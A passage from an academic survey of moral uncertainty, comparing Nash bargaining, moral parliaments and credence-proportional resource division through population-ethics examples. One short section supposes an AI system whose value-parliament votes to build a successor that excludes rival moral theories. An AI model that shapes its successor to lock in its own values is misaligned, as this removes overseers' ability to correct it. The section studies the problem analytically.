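The rat experiments are a bad idea on both theories, and it seems that receiving the application should not affect which of the other proposals he funds. Suppose his credences are equal. Without the rat experiments, the worst values are 10 and 0. He funds disease eradication, which has gains of 5 and 9, because each of the other two proposals has a gain of 0 on one theory. With the rat experiments included, the worst values are −50 and 0. The gains are now 60 and 10 for cash transfers and 65 and 9 for disease eradication, so he funds the cash transfers because the product of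 their gains is larger (600 rather than 585). Taking the worst values only from the Pareto frontier avoids this, because the rat experiments are not on it.

### A compromise that neither theory ranks first

The Nash rule can select an option that no theory ranks first. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, option A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, option B is worth 0.7 on both, and option C is worth 0 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. With the anti-utopia point, which is 0 for each theory, the rule selects B whenever the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

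The range ends at 0.7 because, above that credence in theory 1, the agent can raise the Nash product by moving some probability from B to A. Moving a small amount, e, raises the gain on theory 1 by 0.3e, a proportional increase of (0.3/0.7)e, and lowers the gain on theory 2 by 0.7e, a proportional decrease of e. If p is her credence in theory 1, the move raises the product only if p × 0.3/0.7 is more than 1 − p, which requires p to be above 0.7. The same argument with C in place of A gives the lower limit of 0.3.

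Above 0.7, the rule selects a lottery between A and B. The table shows the probability of B, with the rest going to A, for both disagreement points and for MEC with range normalisation.

| Credence in theory 1 | Nash, anti-utopia point | Nash, random-dictator point | MEC, range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 16% | 0% |

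With the random-dictator disagreement point, B is certain only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. The compromise does worse with this point because credences count twice, in the exponents and in the disagreement point, so a theory with more credence starts from a higher level.

Suppose A becomes 100 times better on theory 1 while B and C stay as they were. Unlike a change of units, this affects the bargain. With equal credences and the anti-utopia point, the agent no longer picks B, because some lotteries between A and C are better than B on both theories. A lottery that gives A a probability of q has gains of 100q on theory 1 and 1 − q on theory 2. If p is the credence in theory 1, the product (100q)^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p) is highest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q equals p. Since p is 1/2 here, she tosses a fair coin between A and C.

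A's probability stays at 0.5 however much better A becomes on theory 1. Under MEC with fixed units, A would win outright. In the settlement choice, an agent with 1 per cent credence in the total view would found the settlements with a probability of 1 per cent, whether there were ten or 100,000.

The drawback of this protection against overpowering is that the Nash rule can be insensitive to high stakes. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and slightly better than abstaining, but has 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably favour abstaining. Under the Nash rule, she eats meat with a probability of 90 per cent, because the size of the possible wrong has no effect when there are only two options. Stakes matter only when there are more options, and then only relative to what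 else is at stake on the same theory. The result therefore also depends on whether she settles several decisions in one bargain or in separate ones.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Nash's independence axiom is the most disputed of the four. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in the 1950s that the best result a party could hope for affects what it can reasonably claim, even if the parties would never have agreed to that result. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the axiom in 1975 with a monotonicity condition. In a bargain between two parties, their solution gives each the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

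With equal weights and A, B and C all available, the Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both select B, which gives each theory 70 per cent of its maximum. If A is removed and the disagreement point stays at zero, theory 1's maximum falls from 1 to 0.7. The Nash rule still selects B, which now gives theory 1 its full maximum and theory 2 only 70 per cent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead selects a lottery with a 77 per cent chance of B and a 23 per cent chance of C, which gives each theory 77 per cent of its maximum.

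Neither solution depends on the units in which a theory measures value, so a theory cannot gain power through large numbers alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the appeal to aspirations has about as much merit for theories as for people, but they do not work out what the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution implies for moral uncertainty. The choice between the two solutions could be important for population ethics. Whether a vast population is possible affects the best result the total view could get, and under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that can change the outcome even if the theories would never have agreed on the vast population.

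### Aversion to moral risk

Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a sum:

log of the Nash product = p₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(x) − d₂) + …

Maximising the product also maximises its logarithm, so the Nash rule is an expected-value rule applied to the logarithm of each theory's gain. Raising a gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100, so the rule favours options that do reasonably well on every theory over options that do very well on some and badly on others.

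The logarithm also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero. An option with no gain on one theory has a Nash product of zero, however little credence the agent has in that theory. If the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, the chosen option must therefore be better than each theory's worst result, provided such an option exists.

This causes a problem that Greaves raises at the end of her slides. Suppose the agent has a little credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. No option brings a gain on that theory, so every option has a Nash product of zero and the rule gives almost no guidance. The agent could leave such theories out. But because the rule ignores units, a negligible difference in value between two outcomes would then take a theory from no influence to the full weight of its credence.

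Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the aversion to risk with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. The first act is worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 in one state, and the reverse in the other. The second act is worth 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 in both states. If the agent has equal credence in the two theories and they share a scale, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5, so MEC ranks them equally. With the disagreement point at zero, the Nash product is 1.5 for the first act and about 1.41 for the second, so the Nash rule selects the first.

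This is an odd kind of caution. The first act is a gamble on both theories, while the second has a certain result on each. The rule averages an act's possible outcomes on each theory before taking the logarithm, so it treats an act that could turn out very well or very badly on every theory the same as one that is certain to be moderately good, as long as their expected values on each theory are equal.

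The Nash rule gives its strangest results when an agent can compromise between two theories. Suppose James has a fixed budget for charity, is unsure whether money does more good when spent on poverty or on animal welfare, and knows that each extra pound given to a cause does as much good as the last. With the anti-utopia point, the Nash rule allows him to divide the money in proportion to his credences, as many donors would like to do. But it equally allows him to use a weighted lottery to choose one cause and give it all the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they are right, the Nash rule does not capture the intuition in favour of splitting that seemed to support it.

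They consider the reply that if many donors each hold a lottery, the total will be divided anyway. They answer that this solves a problem of coordination between donors, not the problem of moral uncertainty. The reply also does not apply to a choice that humanity makes only once, such as how many people will ever live.

If an agent divides her credence equally between the total view and the person-affecting view, the Nash rule with the anti-utopia point selects a coin toss between Small and Large. Measured from each view's worst outcome, the coin toss gives the two views expected gains of 2,100 billion and 375 billion. Medium gives them gains of 2,200 billion and 250 billion, which have a smaller product. The lottery can only end with 10 billion people or a trillion, even though a population of 100 billion would look like the natural compromise.

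MEC never ranks a lottery above every option in it. It recommends splitting a budget only if returns diminish according to at least one of the theories. Greaves adds that people are also inclined to split when they are uncertain about facts, although the Nash rule gives them no reason to split in those cases. This suggests that the intuition is not about moral uncertainty.

### When a theory with 1 per cent credence still gets its way

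Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and her credence that they can suffer is tiny but well above 1 in 100 billion, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. Many people would call this fanatical. If she followed the Nash rule with the anti-utopia disagreement point and had only two options, her chance of helping insects would be no higher than her credence that they matter. With other disagreement points, a theory with very little credence can still determine the choice.

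Suppose theory 1 favours option a₁, theory 2 favours option a₂, and the agent can choose either of them or any lottery between them. The Nash rule selects a₂ for certain if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

If p₂ is 0.01, the left side is 1/99. The numerator of the first bracket is how much worse a₂ is than a₁ on theory 1, and the denominator is how much worse the disagreement point is than a₂ on that theory. The second bracket equals 1 if the disagreement point is as bad as a₁ on theory 2. In that case, bargaining selects a₂, the option theory 2 favours, when the loss on theory 1 from moving from a₂ to the disagreement point is more than 99 times the loss from moving from a₁ to a₂.

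A numerical example shows how the outcome shifts before it reaches that point. Let each option be worth 1 on the theory that favours it and 0 on the other, and put the disagreement point at −D on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. The rule then selects a₁ with probability 0.99 − D/100. When D is 0, this is 99 per cent, matching the agent's credence in theory 1. It falls to 49 per cent when D is 50 and to zero when D is 99, although the agent's credence has not changed.

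This is familiar from bargaining between people, where a party that would suffer terribly if talks failed has a weak position and accepts poor terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the comparison explains the result but does not make it easier to accept for someone who objects to fanaticism. In population ethics, the same result could arise if the baseline were the extinction of everyone alive today. Extinction would be a disaster on a person-affecting view, but on a critical-level view with a high enough critical level, it might be no worse than a future full of mediocre lives. A small credence in the critical-level view could then decide the outcome.

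This cannot happen with two options and the anti-utopia point, because D is then 0 by definition. It can happen if options off the Pareto frontier count towards the anti-utopia point, since one option that is terrible on theory 1 and useless on theory 2 can make D arbitrarily large. Abdullah's rat experiments had a milder version of this effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether the condition holds in real cases and whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

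### How different bargaining is from normalised MEC

An agent who wants to limit overpowering could instead keep MEC and normalise the theories, which would often give the same advice. In the example with options A, B and C, both methods select the compromise for exactly the same credences. Range normalisation also makes Abdullah switch to cash transfers when the rat experiments become an option, and the solution is again to normalise over the Pareto frontier only.

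The logarithmic form explains the resemblance. Near the selected option, a small change in theory i's value alters the sum by pᵢ times the change, divided by the theory's gain. The rule therefore behaves like MEC with an exchange rate of 1 divided by each theory's gain, so a unit of value counts for more if the theory has gained little. This rate varies with the theory's gain from the bargain, whereas range normalisation keeps it fixed.

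No version of MEC is equivalent to the Nash rule, because MEC always satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which the Nash rule violates. The axiom implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either of them. But with equal credences and the anti-utopia point, A and C each have a Nash product of zero, while a coin toss between them has a product of 0.5.

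Whether that is a defect is disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count it as an objection by itself, since any real alternative to MEC must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory. But Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, use a theorem of John Harsanyi's to argue that, in a one-off decision, every rational procedure amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the theories' values. The Nash rule does not maximise such a sum for any fixed set of weights, so if they are right, it is irrational.

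Their argument is stronger for a single unsure agent than for a group. When people disagree, tossing a coin can be better than simply choosing either side's option, because it gives both sides a fair chance. An unsure agent doesn't owe anyone that chance, so the Nash rule may be more useful for an extrapolation scheme than for her.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining seemed inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of how it treats lotteries and because it depends on how the agent groups her decisions. They thought the strongest reason to prefer bargaining was that it resists fanaticism somewhat better. The abstract of a working-paper version, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), gives the same verdict.

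*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) presents bargaining as a way of making Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament precise, without the voting. According to the abstract, the bargaining model behaves in many of the ways people had hoped, but so does maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with structural normalisation, and which is better is an open question.

The objections remain. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the article's objection about how decisions are grouped, which is worded as it was in the draft, and cite its concern that following the rule will sometimes require randomising. They are more optimistic than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt about answering both. In one version of their theory, the agent chooses whichever option has the highest probability in the lottery that the bargain produces. This avoids randomising, but when there are only two options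 and no room for a deal, the agent always follows the theory with more credence.

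## Moral parliaments and proportional-chance voting

The first public sketch of a moral parliament already included picking the likeliest option from a lottery instead of running the lottery. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) asked an unsure agent to imagine that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and she acts on the result. If her credence is 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism, she might live selfishly in most respects but give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the few utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other questions to secure this funding.

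In Bostrom's proposal, the delegates falsely believe that votes set probabilities, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of becoming the decision. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. If the delegates knew this, a bloc with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else. A real lottery, however, would sometimes make the agent do what almost no delegate wanted. Bostrom presented the parliament as a rough metaphor that left a good deal undetermined.

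### How the voting works

Newberry and Ord (2021) give the fullest statement of the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, and proportional-chance voting is their preferred rule. The agent with credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the total, critical-level and person-affecting views could have a parliament of 100 delegates, split 20, 30 and 50. Each motion has a list of options. Before voting, the delegates may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion, believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. But the agent takes the option with the most votes, as in Bostrom's version.

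The belief that a lottery will decide the vote gives small parties bargaining power. Heitzig and Simmons point out in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that under majority rule even a faction with 49 per cent of the votes may be unable to influence a single decision. In the imagined lottery, with 100 seats, each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance of winning, whichever party casts it. A party with 80 seats therefore still has a reason to offer concessions to a party with 5.

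Without negotiation, proportional-chance voting would amount to drawing one ballot at random, which can miss a good compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) show this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* with three options. The first is worth 100 on theory 1 and nothing on theory 2, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 99 on both. A random ballot never selects the third, because neither theory ranks it first. With equal credences, the expected value is therefore 50 on each theory. Delegates who can make a deal would all vote for the third option, which guarantees 99 on each.

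Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises more readily than MEC does. Suppose option A is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, option B is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.55 on both. If theory 1 has a credence of 0.7, MEC picks A, because its expected value is 0.7 and the compromise's is 0.55. In the parliament, if everyone votes for their favourite, theory 1's delegates expect 0.7 and theory 2's expect 0.3. If 60 delegates instead vote for the compromise and 40 for A, the compromise has the most votes and both groups' expectations rise, to 0.73 and 0.33.

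The agent then carries out the compromise for certain, which is worth 0.55 on theory 1. Theory 1's delegates would have done better to refuse the deal, which they accepted only because they were wrong about the voting rule. This harms nobody if the delegates are imaginary. An extrapolation scheme that bargained on behalf of living people could hardly mislead them in the same way, and Newberry and Ord concede that delegates in a real parliament would eventually see through the deception.

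They also suggest that a parliament can reach compromises that MEC never selects, namely those worth less on both theories than some lottery between A and B. This does not seem right for their preferred rule. If the seats are evenly split and the compromise is worth 0.45 on both theories, each party expects 0.5 from voting for its favourite, so delegates who maximise expected value would reject the compromise.

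### A trade over two population motions

To illustrate vote trading, suppose the parliament with 20, 30 and 50 delegates faces two motions. Modest Lives would create 100 billion extra people, each with a lifetime welfare of 5, and raise the welfare of each of the 10 billion living people by 1, since the newcomers would support them in old age. Settlement Tax would take 20 units of welfare from each living person to found settlements where 10 billion people would each have a welfare of 40. The table gives the value of passing each motion rather than rejecting it, in billions.

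| View | Delegates | Modest Lives | Settlement Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | +510 | +200 |
| Critical-level, level 10 | 30 | −490 | +100 |
| Person-affecting | 50 | +10 | −200 |

If nobody trades, Modest Lives gets 70 votes and Settlement Tax gets 50. The critical-level delegates would lose the vote they care about most. For them, moving one vote on Modest Lives is worth 4.9 billion, and moving one on Settlement Tax is worth 1 billion. The person-affecting delegates have the opposite priorities. For them, moving one vote is worth 0.1 billion on Modest Lives and 2 billion on Settlement Tax.

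So a critical-level delegate offers to vote against the tax if a person-affecting delegate votes against Modest Lives. The first gains 3.9 billion in expectation and the second 1.9 billion. If all 30 critical-level delegates make this swap, support for Modest Lives falls from 70 votes to 40 and support for the tax from 50 to 20, so both motions fail. Each party gets its way on the motion that matters more to it. The delegates need to know only how much each motion matters to them relative to the other, so they don't have to compare units of value between views.

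The trade lowers expected value by 213 billion on the total view, so that view's 20 delegates all offer to vote against the tax if the person-affecting delegates make only 15 swaps with the critical-level delegates instead of 30. Both parties to the new deal do better under it, and Modest Lives now passes with 55 votes. The critical-level delegates would then want to improve their own offer. The outcome depends on who negotiates first and whether agreements bind, and Newberry and Ord give no rule about either.

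They also don't determine the rate at which delegates trade votes. The critical-level delegates would still gain slightly if they gave all 30 of their votes on the tax for 7 votes on Modest Lives. At that rate, Modest Lives passes by 63 votes to 37, but if votes trade one for one, it fails by 60 to 40. A specific bargaining theory, such as Nash's, could determine the rate.

### What a seat count limits

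If the settlements would hold 10 trillion people instead of 10 billion, the tax is worth about 400,000 billion on the total view, 300,000 billion on the critical-level view, and still −200 billion on the person-affecting view. Under MEC, the gains on the first two views outweigh the loss on the third, so the tax is the better option.

In the parliament, the tax starts with the same 50 votes as before. Its supporters would now trade almost anything for more votes, but they have little that the other side wants. The person-affecting delegates lose 2 billion for every vote they switch to the tax and gain only 0.1 billion for every vote that others switch to Modest Lives. The critical-level delegates could therefore trade all 30 of their votes on Modest Lives for only one vote on the tax. That vote breaks the tie, so the tax passes. But if the person-affecting view had 55 seats, the other 45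 delegates could gain at most two votes by trading, and the tax would fail however large the promised number of settlers, unless somebody proposed a better version.

A theory's seat count limits its influence because its credence determines how many votes its delegates have, while its stakes determine only how they spend them. As under the Nash rule, changing a theory's units makes no difference, because its delegates would offer the same trades. Raising the stakes on one motion makes them spend more votes on it, up to all they have.

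There is no such limit on what other parties will give up to avoid a disaster. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a "doomsday button", for example an action that shuts down the whole Internet for good. Its value is −10,000 on one theory, with a credence of 0.6, and −1,000 on a second, with a credence of 0.399. A third theory, with a credence of 0.001, favours it. They use this case to argue against leaving grave choices to chance, since if the agent actually ran the lottery at every decision, the button would have about a 63 per cent chance of being chosen at least once in 1,000 decisions. They also consider drawing lots only once, over complete policies, but doubt that this would help in practice, because many teams would deploy many agents and every revision of the credences would require a new draw.

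Choosing the option with the most votes avoids this, because an option with one vote in 1,000 never wins, but the delegates bargain in the belief that it might. Under the first theory, the best option is worth 100 and a tolerable alternative 50. To remove the single vote for the button, that theory's delegates would move up to 202 of their own votes from the best option to the alternative. The lone delegate can therefore demand an enormous concession for dropping an option that would never have won. Delegates of another theory could even gain by pretending to want the button.

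This resembles the weakness of Nash bargaining when the disagreement point is terrible for one party. Newberry and Ord count the incentive to appease small minorities as an advantage, and it often is one, but it also rewards threats. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 thread in which users of the forum LessWrong tried to formalise the model, quotes Bostrom as wanting to forbid blackmail among the delegates, though he had not fully specified what that means. One contributor proposed replacing clever delegates with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals. That would stop delegates from inventing new threats, but someone would still have to decide which deals the algorithm should accept.

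### When there is nothing to trade

The thread's simplest counterexample is a single decision between two options, where the size of the stakes has no effect, just as in the Nash bargain over eating meat. If theory 2 is slightly more probable than theory 1, the option that is better on theory 2 wins, even if it is only barely better on that theory and terrible on theory 1, because theory 1's delegates have nothing to offer in exchange. The LessWrong contributors suggested adding dummy bills that would never take effect, or having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise. The counterexample is worrying for population ethics because humanity may make one choice that matters far more than all its others. Delegates for a theory on which only the size of the future population matters would have little to concede on other decisions in return for support on that choice.

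More options on a single motion help only if the delegates coordinate. Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her credences are 0.4 in a view that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in a view that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 0.1 in a view that counts all animals, and 0.2 in an absolute rule against eating pork. Her favourite theory permits only the pie, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. They think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, as MEC probably would, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

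The example does not contain enough detail for a formal verdict, and the curry might not win. The ten delegates who speak for all animals can offer only their own votes, which already go to the curry. Suppose the 20 anti-pork delegates, who have no preference between the linguine and the curry, also vote for the curry. The pie then has 40 votes and the other two dishes have 30 each, so Kira eats the pie even though 60 of her 100 delegates consider it impermissible.

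The delegates' false belief about the voting rule makes this mistake more likely. They think the vote is a lottery in which the pie has a 40 per cent chance of winning however the other 60 votes are divided, so they see no need to unite behind one alternative to defeat it. A reply in the LessWrong thread recommends either approval voting, in which delegates can support several options, or voting on one proposal at a time, though voting on one proposal at a time raises other problems.

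### Cycles and sequences of votes

Majority votes between pairs of options can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. This is known as the Condorcet paradox. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for the total, critical-level and person-affecting views, Medium beats both Small and Large, so there is no cycle. But suppose the 10 billion people alive today would have a welfare of 40 in Large, with everyone else still at 5. The person-affecting delegates now prefer Large to Medium, and the results are as follows.

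| Vote | Winner | Supporters of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Large against Medium | Large | Total, person-affecting |
| Medium against Small | Medium | Total, critical-level |
| Small against Large | Small | Critical-level, person-affecting |

Whichever of the three futures the parliament chooses, two thirds of the delegates would vote to replace it with one of the others. If the parliament votes on two futures and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever arranges the votes can therefore choose the size of the population. Bostrom acknowledged that he had no rule for setting the agenda, and Newberry and Ord leave it to common sense. Common sense may be enough for Kira's dinner, but it is inadequate when each future has determined supporters who could arrange the votes to suit themselves.

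Voting on motions separately can also leave every theory worse off. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates, who vote on three motions. Each motion is worth 1 to two of the theories and −3 to the third, and each theory loses on a different motion. If the delegates consider each motion by itself, all three pass by two to one. Each theory then gains 2 and loses 3, for a total of −1, whereas rejecting all three motions would have left it at 0.

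In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson makes a related objection to several rules that avoid comparing value between theories, including my favourite theory and variance normalisation. Each rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the agent has any credence in. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that votes on narrow motions has the same kind of defect.

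Combining the motions would solve the problem, because the delegates would see the whole package and vote it down. A parliament that met once, to settle every choice in the agent's life, would avoid the problem entirely. Newberry and Ord object that nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. Their objection is weaker against an extrapolation scheme, which would already have to model the reflective judgments of billions of people.

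Newberry and Ord think cycles are almost unavoidable for a view that resists fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument about ordinary uncertainty, in which, as in the series of a thousand trades, the only alternatives to cycles are recklessness about tiny chances and excessive timidity. A critic who rejects the parliament because of its cycles therefore needs to say which of those two faults is easier to accept.

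### Delegates who misreport or exclude

One contributor to the thread argued that rational delegates would lie. A delegate who is nearly indifferent about a motion can demand more for switching sides if she claims to oppose it absolutely, so everybody would report extreme views. Another contributor answered that we can stipulate that delegates in an idealised parliament reveal their true values. Newberry and Ord similarly suggest stipulating that delegates have no incentive to misrepresent what they want. This stipulation is legitimate for an agent who is unsure which moral theory is right, because she knows what each of her theories implies. A scheme that polled living people could not rely on it, although one that inferred their values from detailed models of their minds might.

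Participants in two workshops in Boston identified a different problem, which they called ensemble stability. Suppose an AI system's values take the form of a parliament, and the system is about to build a more powerful successor. Some delegates propose that the successor contain only their own theories. Delegates support the proposal if their theory would keep its seats and oppose it otherwise. In the parliament of 20, 30 and 50, the critical-level and person-affecting delegates could remove the total view for good by 80 votes to 20. A contributor reported that no voting system tried at the workshops reliably prevented this.

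Delegates could agree in advance never to vote for such a proposal. Another contributor thought some would refuse, because they might get the chance to exclude their opponents first. A constitutional ban would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes, which is hard to write. The question is pressing for population choices because the side that wins the first vote may decide who exists to take part in later ones.

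### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord also use the parliament as a general framework, in which other rules for moral uncertainty reappear with different procedures.

| Rule for moral uncertainty | Parliamentary procedure |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | The party with the most delegates has absolute power |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | Approval voting, with no deals or tactical votes |
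| MEC | Delegates honestly score every option on a common scale, and the highest total wins |
| MEC with range normalisation | The same, but each delegate gives the worst option 0 and the best option 1 |

The framework makes some faults easier to see, since few people would defend giving absolute power to the largest party when it has only 30 per cent of the seats. But if every rule is a kind of parliament, telling people to follow their moral parliament doesn't tell them which rule to use. Newberry and Ord say that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

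A calculation in the thread indicates that allowing deals changes the outcome. Two choices, one between A and B and one between C and D, are equally likely to arise. According to theory 1, which has a credence of 2/3, A is better than B and C is better than D, with twice as much at stake in the first choice. According to theory 2, B and D are better, with twice as much at stake in the second. Any normalisation that treats the theories alike selects A and ranks C and D exactly equal. A Nash bargain that starts from the random-dictator point also selects A, but it gives C a probability of only 1/4, so the second choice usually goes to D, as theory 2 recommends. That bargain gives the theories equal bargaining power. Weighting their power by credence raises the probability of C to 1/3, so D is still more likely.

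Heitzig and Simmons show how a formula could replace the bargaining over a single motion. In their method, MaxParC, each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 means that the voter will approve the option if fewer than 10 per cent of voters refuse to. The method then draws a ballot at random and selects, from the options approved on it, the one with the most approvals overall. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, delegates on both sides could safely give the option worth 99 a rating of 10, because if either side withheld its approval, the other side would not approve the option either, and both would again expect 50.

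Heitzig and Simmons compared MaxParC and a lottery based on the Nash product with eight other methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They found that their two methods produced overall welfare comparable to that of common voting rules. But MaxParC runs its lottery when there is no consensus, so the doomsday button would still have a small chance of being chosen. MaxParC also handles each motion separately, so the critical-level delegates could not use their votes on the settlement tax to defeat Modest Lives.

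## Dividing resources among views in proportion to credence

In a moral parliament, an agent's credence in a theory determines how many votes its delegates have. A third family of procedures instead divides her resources among theories in proportion to her credence in each. If she is 20 per cent confident in the total view, an imagined representative of that view owns 20 per cent of her money and time. Representatives can spend their shares, trade with one another, or sign contracts about what they will do.

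Under the basic rule, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality, someone with x per cent credence in a theory should use x per cent of her resources as that theory recommends. Many donors torn between causes already do something like this. But the rule doesn't apply when there is nothing to divide, and it can waste money when two theories recommend opposite things. Three closely related proposals try to fix these problems by adding a market.

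### Three versions of the market

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes an investment banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40 per cent in one on which charities that protect future generations from climate change are best. The theories agree about everything else. The first theory's representative therefore owns 60 per cent of the money, the second's owns 40 per cent, and neither has anything to offer the other. Each spends its share on its favourite cause, so the banker should divide her donations 60 to 40.

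Lloyd's main argument is an analogy with scarcity. Every society has more wants than resources, and one way to settle the conflict is to give each person a fair share and let them trade. Informed people only agree to trades that make them better off, so trade improves on the starting shares without anyone having to compare people's satisfaction. Lloyd suggests that being unsure about morality is like being pulled in different directions by parts of oneself, and that those parts could settle their conflict in the same way.

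The Nash rule can also recommend a 60–40 split here, but only if neither theory is averse to risk. If, on the first theory, the value of health spending rises with the square root of the amount, bargaining from the random-dictator point gives health charities only half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect its share.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, reaches nearly the same rule by analogy with friends bargaining over where to eat. If the theories have the same priorities, their representatives have nothing to negotiate. If their aims conflict, the representatives look for a trade, and if their aims are unrelated, each spends their own share. His main example of unrelated aims is someone choosing between reducing existential risk and reducing poverty, with 60 per cent credence in the total view and 40 per cent in a person-affecting view. Under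 MEC, she would give everything to reducing existential risk even if her credence in the total view were 1 per cent. Under Plant's rule, she would give 60 per cent of her money to reducing existential risk, or 1 per cent if her credence were that low.

Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd and Plant, use the Nash bargaining solution to set the terms of a deal. They take proportional spending as the disagreement point and give every representative equal bargaining power, so credence affects the outcome only through the size of the shares. Lloyd's own formula differs so that it can also cover theories that do not rank lotteries by expected value. For each efficient deal that leaves nobody worse off, Lloyd calculates the fraction of such deals that each theory ranks no higher than that one. The best deal is the one whose lowest fraction across the theories is highest.

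| Version | How the representatives settle a deal | What happens when a choice cannot be divided |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | The deal that ranks highest for the theory that ranks it lowest | A lottery with tickets in proportion to credence |
| Plant | Ordinary judgment about bargaining | Favours traded over time, or the stronger theory prevails |
| Kaczmarek and colleagues | The Nash solution, starting from proportional spending | A lottery, or the likeliest result of one |

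### When there are gains from trade

The simplest reason to trade is that theories value different resources. Lloyd's example is Kathleen, who must choose a career and decide where to donate. On one of her theories, the world most needs climate researchers, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. The climate representative can therefore trade its share of her wealth and wages for some of the other representative's share of her working hours. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would warrant, and gives all her donations to global health.

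Economies of scale can make such a deal more attractive or prevent it. Two half-careers usually achieve less than one whole career, which gives the representatives a reason to agree on a single job. But if climate research is only possible full-time, the climate representative must trade for all of Kathleen's hours, and it may not have enough to offer. If it doesn't, both representatives put their hours into software development, and Kathleen divides the extra income between the two causes in proportion to her credences.

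Representatives can also do better by pooling their resources to buy something that several theories value. In another of Lloyd's cases, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend on three goods. Each unit spent on the first good is worth 10 on theory 1 and −10 on theory 2, each unit spent on the third is worth the reverse, and each unit spent on the second is worth 9 on both. If each theory's representative spends its 50 units on its favourite good, the total value is zero on both theories. If they agree to buy only the second good, the total is 900 on both.

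Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this to a disagreement about population. Jane is torn equally between the total view and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong even if they will be happy. She can give to a fertility charity, a contraception charity, or one that supplies malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that each receives, the values are:

total view = 10f − 10c + 3m

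anti-natalism = −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, half the money goes to creating people and half to preventing their creation, so the total value is zero on both theories. Under the Nash bargaining solution, all the money goes to malaria nets, which have a value of 3 on both theories.

Plant suggests that a deal like this may fail when one side is much richer, because the richer side would tolerate a little opposition. With Jane's numbers, the deal would get smaller but not disappear. If her credence in the total view is 80 per cent, the Nash solution gives 56 per cent of the money to fertility and 44 per cent to malaria nets. The anti-natalist representative stops funding contraception, and the other representative gives up some fertility spending in return.

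However, equal bargaining power brings back a problem that the weighted Nash rule had solved. Suppose Jane divides her 80 per cent credence between two copies of the total view. Three representatives now bargain instead of two, and the fertility charity's share rises from 56 to 60 per cent even though her beliefs have not changed. Weighting the representatives by credence would remove this effect. Lloyd's rule avoids this problem because a copy of a theory ranks the deals as the original does.

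### Satiation

Lloyd remarks that the banker's moral uncertainty would not matter if she had unlimited money, since she could give both causes more than they could use. In population ethics, such abundance might satisfy a person-affecting view but not the total view. A person-affecting view counts a fixed group of people, and there may be a limit to how much resources can do for them, whereas on the total view more resources can always support additional people.

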